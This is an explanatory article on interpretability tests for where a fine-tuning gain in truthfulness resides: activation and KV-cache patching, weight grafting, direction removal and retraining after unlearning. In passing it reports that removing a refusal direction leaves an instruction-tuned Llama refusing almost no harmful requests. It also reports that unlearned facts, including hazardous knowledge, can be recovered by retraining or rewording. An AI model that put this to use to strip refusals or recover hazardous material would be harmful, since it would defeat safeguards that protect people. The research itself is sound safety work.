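Patching a model's internal states at different positions in the prompt can show whether training changed how the model reads a text or what it does afterwards. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 before and after supervised fine-tuning, on prompts containing textbook summaries. The base model scored −0.12 on the study's measure and the tuned model scored −0.50. When the tuned model's states for the summary were copied into the base model, the base model's score stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 at all 12 layers tested. Copying the states for the tokens after the summary moved the score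 to −0.50 at layer 12. Copying the base model's states for those later tokens into the tuned model moved the tuned model's score to −0.02 at layer 14. In these tests, training seems to have changed how the model used the summary rather than how it represented it.

A failed patch from the new model into the old one is weak evidence that the gain is not in the activations. Du and colleagues also patched activations between base and post-trained models while the models labelled statements as true or false. Patching from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They took this to mean that post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones. The base model's later layers might not be able to use the new representations because they were never trained on them. The tester should therefore patch in both directions.

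*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) provides another test, using the vectors called keys and values that a model's attention layers compute from the prompt and reuse during generation. A base model receives the keys and values computed by a fine-tuned version, then generates text with its own weights. In the study, this transferred conventions and dispositions, but capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation. If a truthfulness gain transferred this way, it would resemble a disposition to state known facts. But the prompt's keys and values might also carry a newly learned fact about Australia, so the tester should repeat the experiment using the average change in keys and values across unrelated questions.

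### Exchange weights by layer or by sparse subset

*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the place where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching finds, from its source in the weights. To look for the source, a tester gives the old model some of the new model's weights. If $\gamma$ is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per weight, the combined model is

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma\odot\theta_{\text{new}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{old}}.$$

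In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues applied this formula to RoBERTa-base, an older model that classifies text instead of generating it. They fine-tuned the model on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. To choose which weights to transfer, they started with those that had changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent to improve performance on the task.

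Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task trained with the larger datasets. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully tuned one 92.3%. Grafting the same number of weights chosen at random, or those that had changed most, worked much worse. GPT-2, which does generate text, needed 0.05% of its weights.

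The choice of those 8,500 weights can itself contain a lot of information about the task, because there are about $2^{125{,}000}$ ways to choose them out of 85 million. This weakens the case for locating the skill in the weights themselves. A mask for truthfulness should therefore be chosen on some topics and tested on others. The result also depended on the training algorithm. Models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, had no such small subset unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving weights. So a failure to find a sparse subset may reflect how training spread its changes across the weights.

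In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) changed the weights at selected token positions. They taught four models invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films, using 1,000 film records and about 10,000 training texts per dataset. They then gave the models one actor's name and asked for a co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the five most probable.

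Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those positions recovered almost none of it. In some cases, either position alone was enough. The models could retrieve the fact while reading the name or just before answering.

Nief and colleagues also trained a model on texts of the same form that left out the tested facts. They combined its weights with those of the fully trained model to separate learning the task from learning the facts. At the last token, the changes to attention mainly concerned the task, while the MLPs in the final layers held changes specific to the facts. For a similar comparison on truthfulness, a tester could fine-tune a copy of the old model on true answers that don't include Australia's capital. If weights from this copy make the old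 model answer "Canberra", the old weights probably stored the fact already.

Exchanging whole layers can show whether changes in different parts of the model depend on each other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) replaces the late layers once after the base model's earlier states and once after the fine-tuned model's, then compares the two effects. Let $A(\text{lower},\text{upper})$ be the accuracy of a model built from lower and upper layers. The difference between the effects is

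$$\big[A(\text{new},\text{new})-A(\text{new},\text{old})\big]-\big[A(\text{old},\text{new})-A(\text{old},\text{old})\big].$$

Suppose the new upper layers raise accuracy from 40% to 44% with the old lower layers, but from 58% to 70% with the new lower layers. The 8-point difference between these gains ($12-4$) comes from the combination, so it would be wrong to assign it to either half.

### Remove the truth direction from the new model

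Patching and weight exchange test whether something is enough to produce the gain. The removal test asks whether the gain depends on a particular direction. If $\hat t$ is a truth direction of length 1, Du and colleagues' formula for removing a direction is

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat t\,\hat t^{\top}h.$$

This sets the activation along $\hat t$ to zero. The gentler version, which replaces it with its average $m$, is

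$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat t^{\top}h - m)\,\hat t.$$

For example, if the activation is $(5,2)$, the truth direction is $(1,0)$ and the average along it is 4, the gentler version gives $(4,2)$.

Du and colleagues tested two versions of the same Llama model by removing each version's own refusal direction. The instruction-tuned version then refused almost no harmful requests, but the version with supervised fine-tuning alone still refused 79% of them, down from 99%. Refusal in that second version may use several directions, or the researchers may have estimated its direction poorly. The same two possibilities would remain if a truthfulness gain survived the removal of a truthfulness direction.

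The tester also has to remove the direction from the old model. Suppose removal cuts the new model's true answers from 70% to 45% and the old model's from 40% to 15%. Both lose 25 points, so the new model is still 30 points ahead. The direction matters for answering questions, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models. If the old model instead falls only from 40% to 38%, most of the gain depends on the direction.

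Removing a random direction is a poor control on its own. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it will rarely have much effect. A better control is to remove a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along $\hat t$, such as one that separates long answers from short ones.

### Retrain on some of the missing facts

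The last measurement tests whether apparently missing facts are still stored. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed it to study unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose dangerous or private information. They count a fact as removed if the final weights don't depend on what the fact was. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation. In symbols, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ between the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the correct answer, $Y$, should be zero.

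Nobody can compute this directly, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test:

1. Choose independent facts, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 157.

If the model recovers facts that were left out of the retraining, it must still have stored them. The researchers tested this with the years of historical events, school and professional subjects, and questions about hazardous knowledge. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, limiting the loss in its other abilities to 5%. After retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on the left-out facts was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

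That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple choice. With four options, a model that had lost all the facts would still score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery of 88% would be a score of about 53%, which is 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. This is still strong evidence that most of the facts had stayed in the weights.

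Two controls make the test more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score across several settings was 31.2% on the birthdays left out of retraining. That is close to guessing, since chance alone moves a score by about 3.5 points with 157 questions and the best of several scores tends to be a lucky one. In the second, they hid facts deliberately by training the lower half of a model's layers to learn the birthdays, then training only the upper half to stop giving them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the rest.

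The return of facts left out of the retraining is good evidence that the model had stored them, but their failure to return doesn't show that they were missing. For birthdays taught by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% after two of the three unlearning methods. Those methods may have erased the birthdays, or hidden each one separately, so that retraining on some could not restore the others.

Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored an unlearned model's performance. Simply rewording the question or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. A tester should try these simpler methods before concluding that a fact is missing.

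To apply the test to truthfulness, a researcher would take questions that the original model gets wrong under every decoding rule, split them so that no fact appears in both parts, and train the model on one part. She should include facts about events after the model's training data ended, which it can only guess. She should also stop training early, because fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it invent more answers to other questions. If the model answers "Canberra" after training on unrelated capitals but still gets the recent facts wrong, the original weights probably stored that answer.

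### A hypothetical case

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model and obtains the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Test | True answers (%) | Compared with the 30-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | – |
| New model | 70 | – |
| Best change of decoding rule | changes of up to 2 points | 7% |
| Old model with the new model's middle-layer activations | 68 | 93% recovered |
| New model without the truth direction | 45 | 83% lost |

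The shares add up to 183%, so they cannot be separate portions of the gain. Each test interferes with the same chain of causes at a different point. Fine-tuning changed the weights, the new weights produced different activations in the middle layers, and those activations led to more truthful answers.

The gain can be in both the weights and the activations. The difference between the models lasts from one question to the next because it is stored in their weights, but during each answer it can reach the output only through activations.

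The 68% score narrows down which weights matter. The old model's upper layers turned the new activations into true answers almost as well as the new model's did, so most of the gain doesn't require changes to the upper layers. If the patch covered every position, a model with the new lower layers and the old upper ones would score the same 68%. Finding the important weights within the lower layers would require swapping fewer weights at a time.

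The 45% suggests that most of the gain depends on the truth direction, but only if removing that direction lowers the old model's score much less. The remaining 5 points could come from another pathway or from chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points with 500 questions. The tester should also check that the patched model gets the same questions right as the new model, because two models can both score about 70% and still differ on many answers.

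None of these figures shows whether the old model knew the facts. The patched activations came from the same questions, so they might have carried a newly learned "Canberra" into the old model. If the tester replaces them with a fixed shift, averaged over other topics, and the old model scores 65%, fine-tuning probably made the model use facts it already stored, because the shift could hardly contain the name of Australia's capital. If the fixed shift gives only 42% and retraining on other facts doesn't help either, fine-tuning more likely added the facts, though this wouldn't prove it.

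### Controls and limits

The tester should compare each intervention, including random directions, with others that disturb the model equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering. They warn that directions with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task by different amounts. For truthfulness, the tester could also measure fluency, refusals and accuracy on questions that both models already answer correctly.

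The final questions should be of types that weren't used to choose the layer, mask, direction or strength. A direction found on TruthfulQA, for example, should be tested on historical dates and the details of scientific papers. Another useful control is to patch from a model fine-tuned on something irrelevant, such as polite letters. If that helps the old model as much as the original patch did, the gain isn't specific to truthfulness.

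Even with good controls, redundant pathways can hide a cause. Suppose a model can recall a fact at either the name of the country or the last token, and either route is enough. Restoring one route then recovers the whole gain, but removing only one loses nothing. Nief and colleagues' experiment with everything except the two important positions addresses this redundancy, but it requires a good guess about which pathways exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that different vectors can steer a model almost equally well, so the direction may not be unique either.

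Patching can also create states that neither model would produce. In *Represented but misread*, copying a tuned model's later states into the base version of Apertus, another open model, gave a score of −0.48 at layer 12, while the tuned model scored −0.04. The combined model behaved unlike both the base and the tuned model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* warns that such states may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Patching in both directions and using smaller patches can reveal some of these artefacts. But even a patching result free of artefacts may not identify the best weights to change, as the mismatch between tracing and editing showed.

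The choice of baseline affects every percentage. Comparing a new assistant with its base model captures everything the assistant learned about following instructions, while comparing it with the previous assistant isolates a smaller change. Unrelated models are harder to compare, because coordinate 500 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 500 in another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three model families using neutral text. Truth and sentiment probes transferred with these maps kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

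Outsiders can run only a few of these tests on a closed model. They can vary the decoding settings that the developer exposes, and if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, they can try a version of the retraining test. Only the developer, and anyone it gives access to the model's internals, can read layers, patch activations, exchange weights or remove directions.
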